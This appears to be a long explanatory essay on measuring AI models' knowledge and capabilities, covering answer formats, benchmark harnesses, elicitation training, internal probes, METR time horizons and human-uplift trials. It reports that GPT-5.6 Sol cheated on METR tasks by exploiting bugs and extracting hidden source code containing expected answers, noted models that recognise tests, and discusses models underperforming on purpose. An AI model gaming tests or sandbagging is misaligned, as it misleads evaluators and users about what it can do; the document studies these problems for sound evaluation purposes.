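Success carried over better from tasks where a model produced a fact itself than from tasks where it only recognised the fact among options. Excluding true-or-false judgements as the new task, facts the model could already produce appeared on time in 40% to 90% of cases, depending on the pair of tasks, compared with 3% to 42% for facts it could only recognise. An examiner should therefore expect success on an open question to carry over to the multiple-choice version more often than the reverse.

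People show a similar difference. Someone may recognise Canberra on a list without being able to name Australia's capital, and we wouldn't conclude that her brain stores the fact twice. Elhelo and colleagues looked for separate stores more directly by searching inside several models for small groups of components that mattered for one fact in one format. In one model, switching off such a group cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by at most 8%.

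This is good evidence that the routes to an answer differ between formats. It's weaker evidence that the fact is stored in several places, because the search favoured groups that didn't affect other formats. A group might instead connect a shared store to one kind of answer, and disabling it would do the same damage. Either way, a model doesn't work like a database that returns the same record to every query. A claim that a model knows a fact is incomplete unless it specifies the tasks in which the model can use that fact.

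Letting the model reason in writing before it answers seems to give it other ways to retrieve a fact. For one set of facts about landmarks, switching off the components for a format cut accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Reasoning also made the model more vulnerable to damage in the components for other formats, as one would expect if it was using them. An examiner who has only seen a model fail when answering immediately should let it reason before concluding that it doesn't know.

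A model may also know a fact and not use it in a decision. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, describe a question in which a festival needs a speaker on feng shui and has two equally experienced candidates, one Chinese and one white American. Models usually answered that either would do, which the benchmark marks as wrong. When asked directly, they correctly associated feng shui with the Chinese candidate. Floro and Benedetto estimate that models know three to six times more than they act upon, though this ratio compares how strongly an association shifts the models' answers and does not count facts. The models may not have failed, since ignoring ethnicity when choosing between equally experienced speakers is defensible. But it would be a mistake to infer from their answer that they did not know the association.

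### One model with two scores

For longer tasks, success depends on the software around the model as well as the question. This software, often called a *harness*, controls which tools the model can use and what information carries over from one step to the next. ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the non-profit ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much the harness can matter. Its puzzle games are unfamiliar and come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people.

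In July 2026, OpenAI complained in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the official software had hidden much of what its model GPT-5.6 Sol could do. OpenAI said the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and deleted the oldest messages once the record grew too long. The model could see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game afresh at each turn. When OpenAI reran the public games with the reasoning kept and older material summarised instead of deleted, the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI had an obvious interest in a higher score, but its explanation is plausible, and ARC Prize's own later tests of another model support it.

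Those tests are in ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. The standard set-up gives every model the same simple interface and lets it carry forward notes that it chooses to keep. The alternative uses the provider's own context management, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long conversations. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra in both, at six levels of reasoning effort:

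| Reasoning effort | Standard set-up | Provider's context management |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The widely quoted scores of 62.7% and 99.9% are the best in each column and come from different levels of effort. At the same level, the gap was between 36 and 81 percentage points. ARC Prize bases each score on a single run, so chance may help explain why Astra did better in the standard set-up with no reasoning effort than with low effort. But chance is a poor explanation for a large gap at all six levels.

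The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* argues that the 99.9% belongs to an assembled system, whereas the product being sold is a model. This would be a serious objection if the harness had supplied the solutions. The Decoder reports a case where much of the skill seems to have been in the harness. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a known game with a hand-made harness but 0% on an unfamiliar game. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, makes the same distinction in The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, rejecting software built for the benchmark but accepting general settings available to every customer.

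Astra's context management is on the acceptable side of this line. It preserves what the model has worked out but contains no knowledge of the games, and Astra's score came from games that are not public. The higher score is therefore better evidence of Astra's capability, just as we would judge a chess player by the games in which she could remember her plan. The lower score is evidence of a narrower skill, playing well when Astra must also decide what to write down. A customer who builds a product without the provider's memory features should expect performance closer to the lower score.

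As The Next Web points out, many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the standard set-up. Astra scored 62.7% in that set-up. Sol's 38.3% with better memory isn't directly comparable with Astra's 99.9% either, because the public games are harder than the hidden ones. Still, the 38.3% score suggests that the software explained part of Sol's poor result and that the model's own limitations explained much of the rest.

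### Training that reveals and training that teaches

Paraphrases and better software leave the model unchanged. Examiners can also train it on examples of the task, in case it has the capability but has never learned to show it in the form the test requires. To test whether this works, researchers need a model that performs badly but that they know can do better. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* created such models by training them to give weak answers by default while retaining a stronger ability.

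In that 2024 paper's experiments, further training on a few good demonstrations often restored the full ability. Training on one task could also restore abilities on other tasks, which the demonstrations could hardly have taught. Recovery was less reliable without good demonstrations, which is a problem when a model can do something that no available person can demonstrate.

An ability that researchers have hidden through brief training may be easier to recover than one that a model has never displayed, so these results don't guarantee that training will reveal every capability a model has. A model may also do badly on purpose, which makes a low score even weaker evidence that it lacks the capability.

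The opposite danger is that the training teaches the capability it was meant to reveal, since models can learn a lot from added examples, as McCoy and colleagues' models did. The number of examples helps to show whether the training taught the capability or revealed it. Suppose a model names few capital cities correctly, and an examiner trains it on the capitals of ten countries. If it then names the capitals of 150 other countries, it must have known them already, because the ten examples did not contain them. If the examiner had trained it on every country, the same result would not show what it knew before.

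Skills are harder to judge than facts, since ten worked examples may be enough to teach a simple rule. The examiner can vary the number of examples and measure the score on new questions. A rise from 20% to 70% after ten examples, with almost no further gain from using 1,000, suggests that the training brought out a skill the model already had. A steady rise as examples are added looks more like learning. The examiner can also give the same examples to a similar model that she has good reason to think lacks the skill. If that model improves just as much, the examples probably taught the skill.

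She also needs enough test questions. If a model's score rises from 30% to 45% on separate sets of 20 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 15 points, so the gain may be due to chance. With 400 questions in each set, the standard error is about 3 points, and the gain is unlikely to be due to chance.

An examiner worried about misuse may not need to settle whether the training revealed the skill or taught it. If 50 examples and an afternoon of computing can make a model succeed at a dangerous task, anyone who can obtain the examples and train the model can do the same. The score before training is more useful to a company that will use the model as delivered.

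## Measurements of a model's internal states

Prompting and further training reveal a model's knowledge only if they lead it to give the right answer. An examiner who can inspect the model can also look for the information inside it. When a language model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to extract information from these numbers, such as whether a statement is true.

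### How researchers train and check a probe

To train a probe for truth, researchers run the model on many statements that they have already labelled true or false, and record its internal numbers at one layer, often for the last token. A linear probe gives each number a weight and turns the weighted sum into a probability:

P(true) = σ(w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ + b)

Here h₁ to hₙ are the model's internal numbers, and σ is again an S-shaped function. Training the probe adjusts the weights w and the constant b to fit the labels, and leaves the model unchanged. The researchers then test the probe on statements they held back from training. If its AUC is well above 0.5, the model's internal states contain information that separates the true statements from the false ones in that set.

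However, the probe may have learned the task itself and found little in the model but the identity of each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, checked this for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. They created a *control task* by giving each word a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could succeed only by memorising words. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, a selectivity of 26 points. A more flexible probe, a small neural network, scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The flexible probe's high accuracy is weak evidence about the language model, because the probe could learn almost any labelling from the same internal states. *Information-Theoretic Probing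 for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is unlike natural language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb in English, but in the control task it always has the same label. Selectivity is a useful measure of how easily a probe can memorise, but it doesn't show whether the probe did so on the real task.

A probe can also pick up something that is visible without looking inside the model. If the false statements contain "not" more often than the true ones, a probe may just detect that word. Researchers can check for this by training a second classifier on the text alone, or on the internal states of a different model. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026), in *Masked by Consensus*, used another model's states to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. On the full test sets, the other model's states mostly worked about as well as the model's own, since the same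 questions tend to be hard for different models. A model's own states had a consistent advantage, of about 5%, only on factual questions where one model was right and the other wrong, and they had no advantage in mathematics.

A model may contain information that it doesn't use in its answers. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes experiments that test for this by changing the internal states. In one, researchers trained a probe to detect a grammatical property, removed the information the probe relied on from the states, and repeated this with new probes. Performance did not always drop much, even when the property had been easy to read. In another, researchers used a probe to adjust the states, and the model got better at matching verbs to their subjects, so it evidently did use that information. A successful probe alone shows only that the information is present. Failure is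 even weaker evidence, because the information may be at another layer or in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### A model that always answered yes

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, used a probe on Qwen3-0.6B, a model with only 0.6 billion parameters that seemed unable to reason logically. They took 30 patterns of logical argument, wrote each out for 20 different subjects, and paired every argument with its true conclusion and a false one that differed by a single edit. In one pair, the true conclusion is that an application builds successfully and a module counts as tested, and the false one swaps the application and the module. They asked the model whether each of the 1,200 conclusions followed from its premises. It answered YES every time, so it was right on exactly half of them.

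A linear probe separated the valid conclusions from the invalid ones with an AUC of 0.964 and an accuracy of 89.8%. The researchers trained it on 29 of the argument patterns and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each pattern, so the probe couldn't succeed by memorising them. Counting how many words a conclusion shared with its premises gave an AUC of only 0.759.

Part of the probe's success was unrelated to logic. When the researchers removed the premises, a probe still reached an AUC of 0.817, presumably because many of the edited conclusions sounded implausible on their own. The best evidence that the model used the premises comes from 46 false conclusions that swapped two roles but kept the same words. Removing the premises cut the AUC for these conclusions from 0.915 to 0.592.

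The researchers then looked for the point at which the model lost this information. For a one-word answer, what matters is the *margin* between two of the model's next-token scores:

margin = score for YES − score for NO

If the model has to choose between the two words, it answers YES whenever the margin is above zero. The margin can be measured without a probe, and valid conclusions usually had larger margins than invalid ones (AUC 0.887). But all 1,200 margins were positive, averaging 4.6 standard deviations above zero, so the model would answer YES to every conclusion, including the invalid ones.

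Moving the threshold from zero to about 2.9 raised the accuracy from 50% to 81%. For example, a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.4 both get a YES under the old threshold, but only the valid one does under the new threshold. The researchers again chose the threshold on 29 patterns and tested it on the remaining one. Using the median margin as the threshold gave the same accuracy without labels, but required knowing that half the conclusions were valid. Someone who asks a single question has no median to use, and a threshold fitted to one phrasing of the prompt worked less well on others. Adjusting the threshold is therefore more useful to an examiner with a large set of similar questions than to an ordinary user.

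An ordinary user could instead put four worked examples in the prompt, which raised the accuracy to about the same level, 81.4%. On the same questions, the examples lowered the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01, while the AUC hardly changed, from 0.880 to 0.893. So the examples mostly corrected the model's bias towards YES and taught it little about which conclusions follow. These measurements are more direct evidence of this than an examiner can get from how fast a score rises with the number of examples. The correlation between the rankings before and after was 0.79, so the examples did change some judgements. Letting the model reason in writing raised its accuracy to 90.2%, which suggests that the reasoning added something beyond a better threshold.

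The same bias explained much of the difference in accuracy between prompts. Villuri and colleagues tried 90 combinations of wording, answer labels and option order on five models. Accuracy fell steadily as the average margin moved away from zero in either direction (rank correlation −0.93), while the quality of the ranking changed much less. A larger model from the same family, with 4 billion parameters, was already right 93.2% of the time. Its margin had an AUC of 0.979 and the probe 0.989, so the probe added very little.

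### Three diagnoses and a maze

Villuri and colleagues propose using the two AUCs to find out why a model's answers are no better than chance:

| Diagnosis | AUC of the margin | AUC of the probe | What they expect to help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong threshold | High | High | A new threshold or worked examples |
| Verdict not read out | Near 0.5 | High | Only access to the internal states |
| Verdict absent | Low | Low | Nothing |

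The small model failed on the logic questions mainly because its threshold was wrong. The probe ranked the conclusions better than the margin did, so the model's answers also failed to reflect some of what it had computed. This second problem was tiny in the 4-billion-parameter model. The probe was right on 52 of the 82 questions that model got wrong, but its overall accuracy of 95% implies that it was wrong on about 30 that the model got right.

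To test whether the method would also detect an absence, the researchers needed a task that the model couldn't do and whose answers couldn't be guessed from surface features. They described an ant that starts at the centre of a grid and makes a series of moves, such as three units left and two units up, and asked whether it ends at a given position. Every false position was the true end of some other path, so the position alone didn't indicate the answer, and a classifier given only the position scored exactly 0.5.

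The 0.6-billion-parameter model again answered YES to everything. On paths of four to six moves, its margin had an AUC of 0.538 and the probe had an AUC of 0.581. The researchers interpret this as an absent verdict. On paths of two or three moves, the figures were 0.587 and 0.704, as one would expect if the model could sometimes follow a short path but mostly failed to use the result.

"Absent" is slightly too strong for the longer paths. With 1,600 independent trials, half of them true, chance would typically move an AUC by only about 0.014, so 0.581 more likely reflects a faint trace of the verdict than none. The diagnosis also applies only to what the model computes before it answers. A model that cannot follow six moves silently may manage if it writes down the position after each one, so an examiner still has reason to try this, despite the claim that nothing will help.

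The scheme also does not account for one of the study's own results. When the researchers replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, the AUC of the 4-billion-parameter model's margin dropped to 0.03 for one order of the options, which means the model ranked the conclusions almost perfectly backwards. It had the verdict but attached it to the wrong letter, and changing the threshold cannot correct that.

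### Clues in the visible answer

An advantage of the logic test is that the model's visible answer is always a single word. Most research on hidden knowledge lets the model write freely, and Villuri and colleagues found that in such studies probes can look better than they are. They asked models to write the conclusions themselves and trained probes to predict which were correct. They also trained a classifier on ten features of the written answer, such as length, format and completeness.

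When a keyword count determined which answers were correct, the ten features had an AUC of 0.870 on new kinds of argument and the probe had 0.856. When two leading language models judged the answers instead, the features did much better than the probe for the 4-billion-parameter model, at 0.947 against 0.818 under the stricter standard. The features did well because these models mostly failed by writing fragments or half a conclusion, which anyone can see without examining the model's internal states. The keyword count also made the comparison less reliable, because it depends on the wording of the answer, as does much of what a probe can read.

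This shows that a probe's success on freely written text proves little unless researchers have checked how well the text alone predicts the same thing. It doesn't show that earlier probes relied on clues in the text. An answer's length may reveal that a proof is unfinished, but it is a much poorer guide to whether Hartford is the capital of Connecticut.

### Facts that models seem to hide

In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) tested four Mistral and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on questions of that kind, along with mathematics, common-sense reasoning and other tasks. Earlier researchers had usually probed the last token of a reply. Orgad and colleagues probed the token where the answer appears, such as "Hartford" in a longer sentence, and this made errors much easier to detect. On trivia questions, their probe for one Mistral model had an AUC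 of 0.85, compared with 0.75 for the best score based on the model's output.

They then sampled 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This raised accuracy on all three tasks they tried. In some groups of questions the gain was 30 to 40 percentage points, including questions on which the model usually gave the same wrong answer but gave the right one at least once. These large gains are partly due to how the researchers formed the groups. If a model gives the same wrong answer most of the time, choosing its most frequent answer always fails, so almost any other method will look good by comparison. But the probe also improved overall accuracy, so it must have captured some information that isn't used in the model's usual way of choosing an answer.

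Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, set out to measure how much knowledge models hide. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on who someone's spouse is, who wrote a book, who made a product and which label released a record. For each question they collected 1,000 sampled answers, added the correct one if it was missing, and scored every candidate. They defined knowledge of a fact, relative to a way of scoring, as:

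K = (pairs of a right and a wrong answer in which the right one scores higher) / (all such pairs)

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. There were two acceptable answers and four wrong ones, which made eight pairs of an acceptable and a wrong answer. When the researchers scored each answer by how likely the model was to write it, K was 3/8. When they asked the model whether each answer was correct and used its probability of replying "True", K was 5/8. A linear probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

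Averaged over models and question types, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on the model's output. The gap was 57% for Gemma but only 14% for Llama. These figures are relative, so a rise in K from 0.5 to 0.7 would count as a 40% gap. They don't mean that the models hide 40% of what they know.

A wrong threshold can't explain this result. Adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves their order unchanged, and K depends only on the order. The probability of replying "True" is also very similar to the margin that Villuri and colleagues used, and the probe still did better. Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in a model's output scores. Their evidence supports this for their logic questions, but they didn't test factual recall, and Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that more knowledge may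 stay hidden when models recall facts.

Gekhman and colleagues' comparison gave the probe some advantages, however. They trained it on about 2,000 questions with known answers, whereas the output scores involved no such training. The right answers in the training examples were generated by taking the model's most likely token at each step, and the wrong ones by more random sampling. The probe may therefore have learned in part to score tidy-looking answers higher. The correct answers the researchers added from a database were probably tidy too. Training a simple classifier on the visible features of each answer, like the one Villuri and colleagues used, would show how much this matters.

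On 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one, although the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. All these attempts used the same wording. Kim and colleagues recovered many answers by rephrasing the question, so rephrasing might also elicit some of these facts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) similarly concludes that the strongest of its 13 models encode over 95% of the facts in its benchmark and fail mainly at recall, especially with rare facts and questions that reverse the usual direction.

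The practical gain for an inquirer was small. Using the probe to choose among the model's own 1,000 answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the correct answer had always been among the candidates, but only an examiner can add an answer that the model never gives.

These studies are good evidence that the internal states of some fairly small models contain information about right answers that their replies don't show. It is uncertain how much of this information remains hidden in the largest current models. The gap between probe and margin shrank as model size increased in the logic test, but that test covered only one task and a few models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. Most outsiders cannot run the experiment on the leading commercial models because they have no access to the internal states.

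### Whether decodable information counts as knowledge

A model doesn't necessarily know everything a probe can read from its internal states. In Craig's terms, a model whose internal states contain the right answer may be only a source of information, like the rings of a tree stump, for a researcher with the right probe. Hewitt and Liang point out that a sufficiently flexible probe with enough training could learn any task from internal states that preserve the whole input. If every decodable fact counted as knowledge, researchers could credit the model with work the probe had done.

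It seems more reasonable to ask whether the information can guide what the model does. The small model in the logic test meets this condition fairly well. The margin decides its answer, and with four worked examples the model answers correctly 81% of the time. Harding and Sharadin's account of capability, which is based on suitable background conditions, would support the same conclusion, at least if that accuracy is reliable enough.

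The case for saying that a model knows an answer is weaker if it never gives that answer in 1,000 attempts. Gekhman and colleagues compare such answers to a word on the tip of the tongue. Someone who can't recall a name may recognise it when she hears it, and most people would say that she knew it all along. But she recognises the name herself, whereas in their experiment a classifier trained by researchers recognises the answer. The model's closest equivalent is its own judgement of whether an answer is true, and on the Volvo question it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score.

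An intervention would give better evidence. If researchers strengthened the pattern the probe reads and the model then named Volvo, the information would at least be in a form the model can use. If nothing changed, the pattern might be a by-product of other processing. Villuri and colleagues acknowledge that they did not try this, so even their account of the logic test rests partly on correlations.

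Even without such proof, a successful probe gives an examiner worried about misuse a reason to try harder to bring the information out.

### What a probe for truth may really detect

A probe is an indicator, and its hit rate and false-alarm rate are measured on cases where the answer is already known. To test a probe for knowledge, researchers need examples of facts the model knows and facts it doesn't, but they usually have a list of true and false statements. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) criticises the assumption that such labels accurately reflect what the model knows. Gekhman and colleagues trained their probe mostly on questions the model had answered correctly, because it probably knew those facts. This is sensible, but it uses the model's answers to validate a method for finding knowledge that its answers don't show.

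The probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanies truth in the training examples. Cheang, Chan and colleagues suggest in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) that this is often recall. For example, a model may wrongly say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, a city he has strong links with, through much the same internal process that produces a correct answer. In a Llama model, methods for detecting errors had AUCs of 0.86 to 0.93 when the wrong answer had no strong link to the subject, but only 0.48 to 0.69 when it did.

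An average can hide this weakness. About 16% of that model's errors were of the Chicago kind, in which it recalls the wrong association. If a method has an AUC of 0.60 on those errors and 0.90 on the rest, its overall AUC is (0.16 × 0.60) + (0.84 × 0.90) ≈ 0.85, which looks respectable. A user who saw only that figure would not know that the method is little better than chance on the Chicago errors.

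A probe may instead detect what the model would endorse. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters whether their own answers were correct. The models' judgements usually agree with the truth, so Lu looked at cases where they confidently disagreed. A probe that tracks truth should score a right answer that the model rejects above a wrong answer that it endorses. Lu built linear probes from right and wrong answers in mathematics and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. In all eight comparisons, the probes tended to give higher scores to the wrong answers that the model endorsed. Lu chose these conflicts deliberately, so they don't show how often such a probe would mislead in ordinary use. But users most need a probe in these cases, because the model is confidently wrong.

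A probe may also fail on kinds of tasks it wasn't trained on. Orgad and colleagues found that their probes transferred between similar tasks, such as two sets of factual questions, but rarely did better than the model's output scores on a different kind of task. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes trained on different tasks had little in common, and that combining several of them did not solve the problem.

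Someone with an unsettled medical question would therefore learn little from a probe trained on trivia. A probe trained on settled medical questions would be better, provided researchers had also tested it on the model's confident mistakes. Even then, whatever has kept doctors from answering the unsettled question may make it different from the settled ones.

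## Test results compared with real tasks

Like a probe, a test can measure one thing well but reveal little about the work people expect it to predict. *Predictive validity* is the degree to which a test's scores predict later performance. Researchers could estimate it for doctors' examinations because they had records of how the doctors' patients fared. To estimate it for AI models, someone has to watch the models, or the people who use them, do the work.

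### Measuring tasks by how long they take people

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, expresses test results in units of human work. A model's *50% time horizon* is the length of task that it should complete half the time, where length means how long a human expert needs. METR (2026) enlarged the test in January to 228 tasks, of which 31 take a person eight hours or more. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, they are mainly programming, machine learning and cybersecurity tasks that a program can mark. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of them, runs each model six times on each task, and fits a curve of this form:

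P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and σ is again an S-shaped function. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

A model's time horizon depends heavily on the success rate used as the threshold. METR put the 50% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, at 16 hours or more. For the 80% horizon, Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives 3 hours and 6 minutes, while Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives 4 hours. A curve through 16 hours at 50% and 3 hours 6 minutes at 80% would cross 90% at about 70 minutes and 99% at about 4 minutes.

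METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because estimating one would require many more tasks, and a few faulty tasks would distort the result. If 2% of the tasks rejected correct solutions, as some in SWE-bench Verified did, even a perfect model could not honestly reach 99%. The assumed shape of the curve is also doubtful for short tasks. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to results from 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Raising a model's horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller advance than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

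A 50% success rate may be enough for someone who can check a result in a minute, discard the failures and try again. But trying again helps only if the model sometimes succeeds on that particular task. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

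The estimates for the best models are also imprecise, because too few of the tasks are hard enough to make them fail. Lee (2026) notes in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. METR calls measurements above 16 hours unreliable.

### Three ways to score cheating

The estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended even more on how METR marked the test. In June, METR (2026) reported that Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same software. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR worked out the 50% horizon under three scoring rules:

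| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval | What the rule assumes about capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model could not have done the task honestly |
| Drop those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The model would have done as well on those runs as on its honest runs at similar tasks |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given | Exploiting the flaw shows the capability that the task tests |

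METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, puts Sol roughly level with Opus 4.6 and behind Mythos. Counting cheating as success would put Sol far ahead of Opus 4.6.

Suppose a model makes ten attempts at a group of long tasks. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the examiner excludes the four attempts with cheating, and 70% if cheating counts as success. If the examiner had prevented the cheating, the model would have succeeded in between three and seven of the ten attempts. Its honest success rate is therefore between 30% and 70%, and the 50% figure is a guess within that range.

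The guess is reasonable only if the model cheats about as often on tasks it could do as on tasks it couldn't. If it cheats mainly when it is stuck, dropping the runs where it cheated removes failures and makes it look more capable than it is. If it cheats because cheating is quicker, counting those runs as failures makes it look less capable than it is. Dropping the runs also left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, which partly explains why the interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. Harding and Sharadin's proposal to count successes only among genuine attempts has the same weakness.

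Counting cheating as success is hard to defend as a measure of programming, because a model that finds the expected answer in hidden code hasn't shown that it can write the program. It has shown that it can find weaknesses in software, which matters for security. For a customer who wants working programs, 11.3 hours is probably the most useful of the three figures, because such jobs rarely come with a hidden answer. But even that figure depends partly on the test set-up, since METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often a model cheats.

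METR concluded from other evidence, including further benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend, that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. OpenAI had the right to approve the post because METR had used confidential information, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions. METR also saw Sol reason about the evaluation environment. A model that recognises a test may behave differently in ordinary use, so even a run without cheating is imperfect evidence of what it will do on real tasks.

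### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR warns that its tasks are "cleaner" than most paid work. They are self-contained and precisely specified, and a program can check whether the solution is right. *Against the METR graph* quotes further differences that METR has acknowledged. The tasks involve no other agents, seldom require careful use of a limited resource and rarely penalise a mistake. Witkin concludes that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will soon replace many workers. That goes too far, because the differences are reasons to expect a gap between test results and performance at work but don't show how large it is.

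Naam tries to measure the gap using data that OpenAI and Google have published about their own staff's use of AI. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from benchmarks were roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which is 33 and 41 times longer.

Part of this gap comes from whose working time is used to measure a task. METR's professionals are new to each task, whereas a company's researchers know their own projects. Naam reports estimates that someone with that knowledge could be up to ten times faster. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 16 minutes might then count as nearly three hours on METR's scale, leaving only a three- or fourfold gap to explain.

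Naam's figures are uncertain in other ways. He raised OpenAI's figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible requests and faulty tools, and the longer estimates were extrapolated from an index of other benchmarks, not measured by METR. Employees also choose which jobs to give a model, and those jobs may not be typical. The data make it likely that benchmarks overstate how long a task a model can handle in these companies, but they don't make it likely that the overstatement is as large as a factor of 33.

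Test results may overstate the rate of progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. METR cautioned that the index behind this estimate covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate the real improvement.

### A model's knowledge and a novice's success

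When a person does the work with a model's help, the result depends on both of them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work that has both beneficial and dangerous uses. The best models already outperformed experts on some written biology tests, which was a reason to expect a large effect. Experts and experienced forecasters predicted that 27% of beginners with access to models would complete the core sequence of tasks, compared with 12% of those without.

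The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 153 participants who had little or no laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The staff who judged the results did not know which group each participant was in. Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the core sequence.

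The trial had only nine successes and about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. Hong and colleagues therefore pooled the results from all five tasks in the study, after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that access to models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The data are thus compatible with anything from a reduction of about a quarter to more than a doubling. A modest benefit is most plausible, because the participants with models were also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked.

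Even a modest benefit is surprising if the models knew more than experts. But the written tests measure whether a model can answer questions that experts have worded in technical language. A beginner has to work out what to ask, notice when the answer is wrong, and then carry out a correct answer with her own hands. Suppose that she asks a usable question 60% of the time, that the model answers usable questions correctly 90% of the time, and that she can carry out half of the correct answers:

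P(success) = 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.27

A perfect model would raise this only to 0.30. If she learned to ask a usable question every time, it would rise to 0.45, with no change in the model's test score.

The trial's results fit this explanation but don't prove it. On one task, the models often gave wrong details, and participants who used them acted sooner but were no more likely to choose correctly. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show the hand movements. On the task where the researchers checked, participants who used the models more did not do detectably better, so more use alone may not solve the problem.

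An expert using the same models might have gained much more, since she would recognise a bad answer and know what to ask next. Newer models and more practised users may also do better than those of 2025. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. An examiner worried about misuse would need to repeat the trial with current models.

### Research questions without an answer key

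In most tests of research ability, a model has to improve a number that a program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave AI agents (models that use tools and work through many steps on their own) the central questions of two papers about AI. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have memorised the findings or looked them up. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and further computing power for experiments. An author of each paper then graded the agent's answer as if reviewing it for a leading conference.

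The agents did all the engineering. They repaired crashed computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the surrounding software, handle other practical matters, extend the deadline and ask for a more readable draft. But the reviewers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

The agents started with ideas similar to those in the original work, but abandoned them after weak experiments on small, hand-picked or artificial data. One agent tried a few methods of detecting a change in the data, and when they failed it concluded that no such method could work, which its reviewer called "a huge leap".

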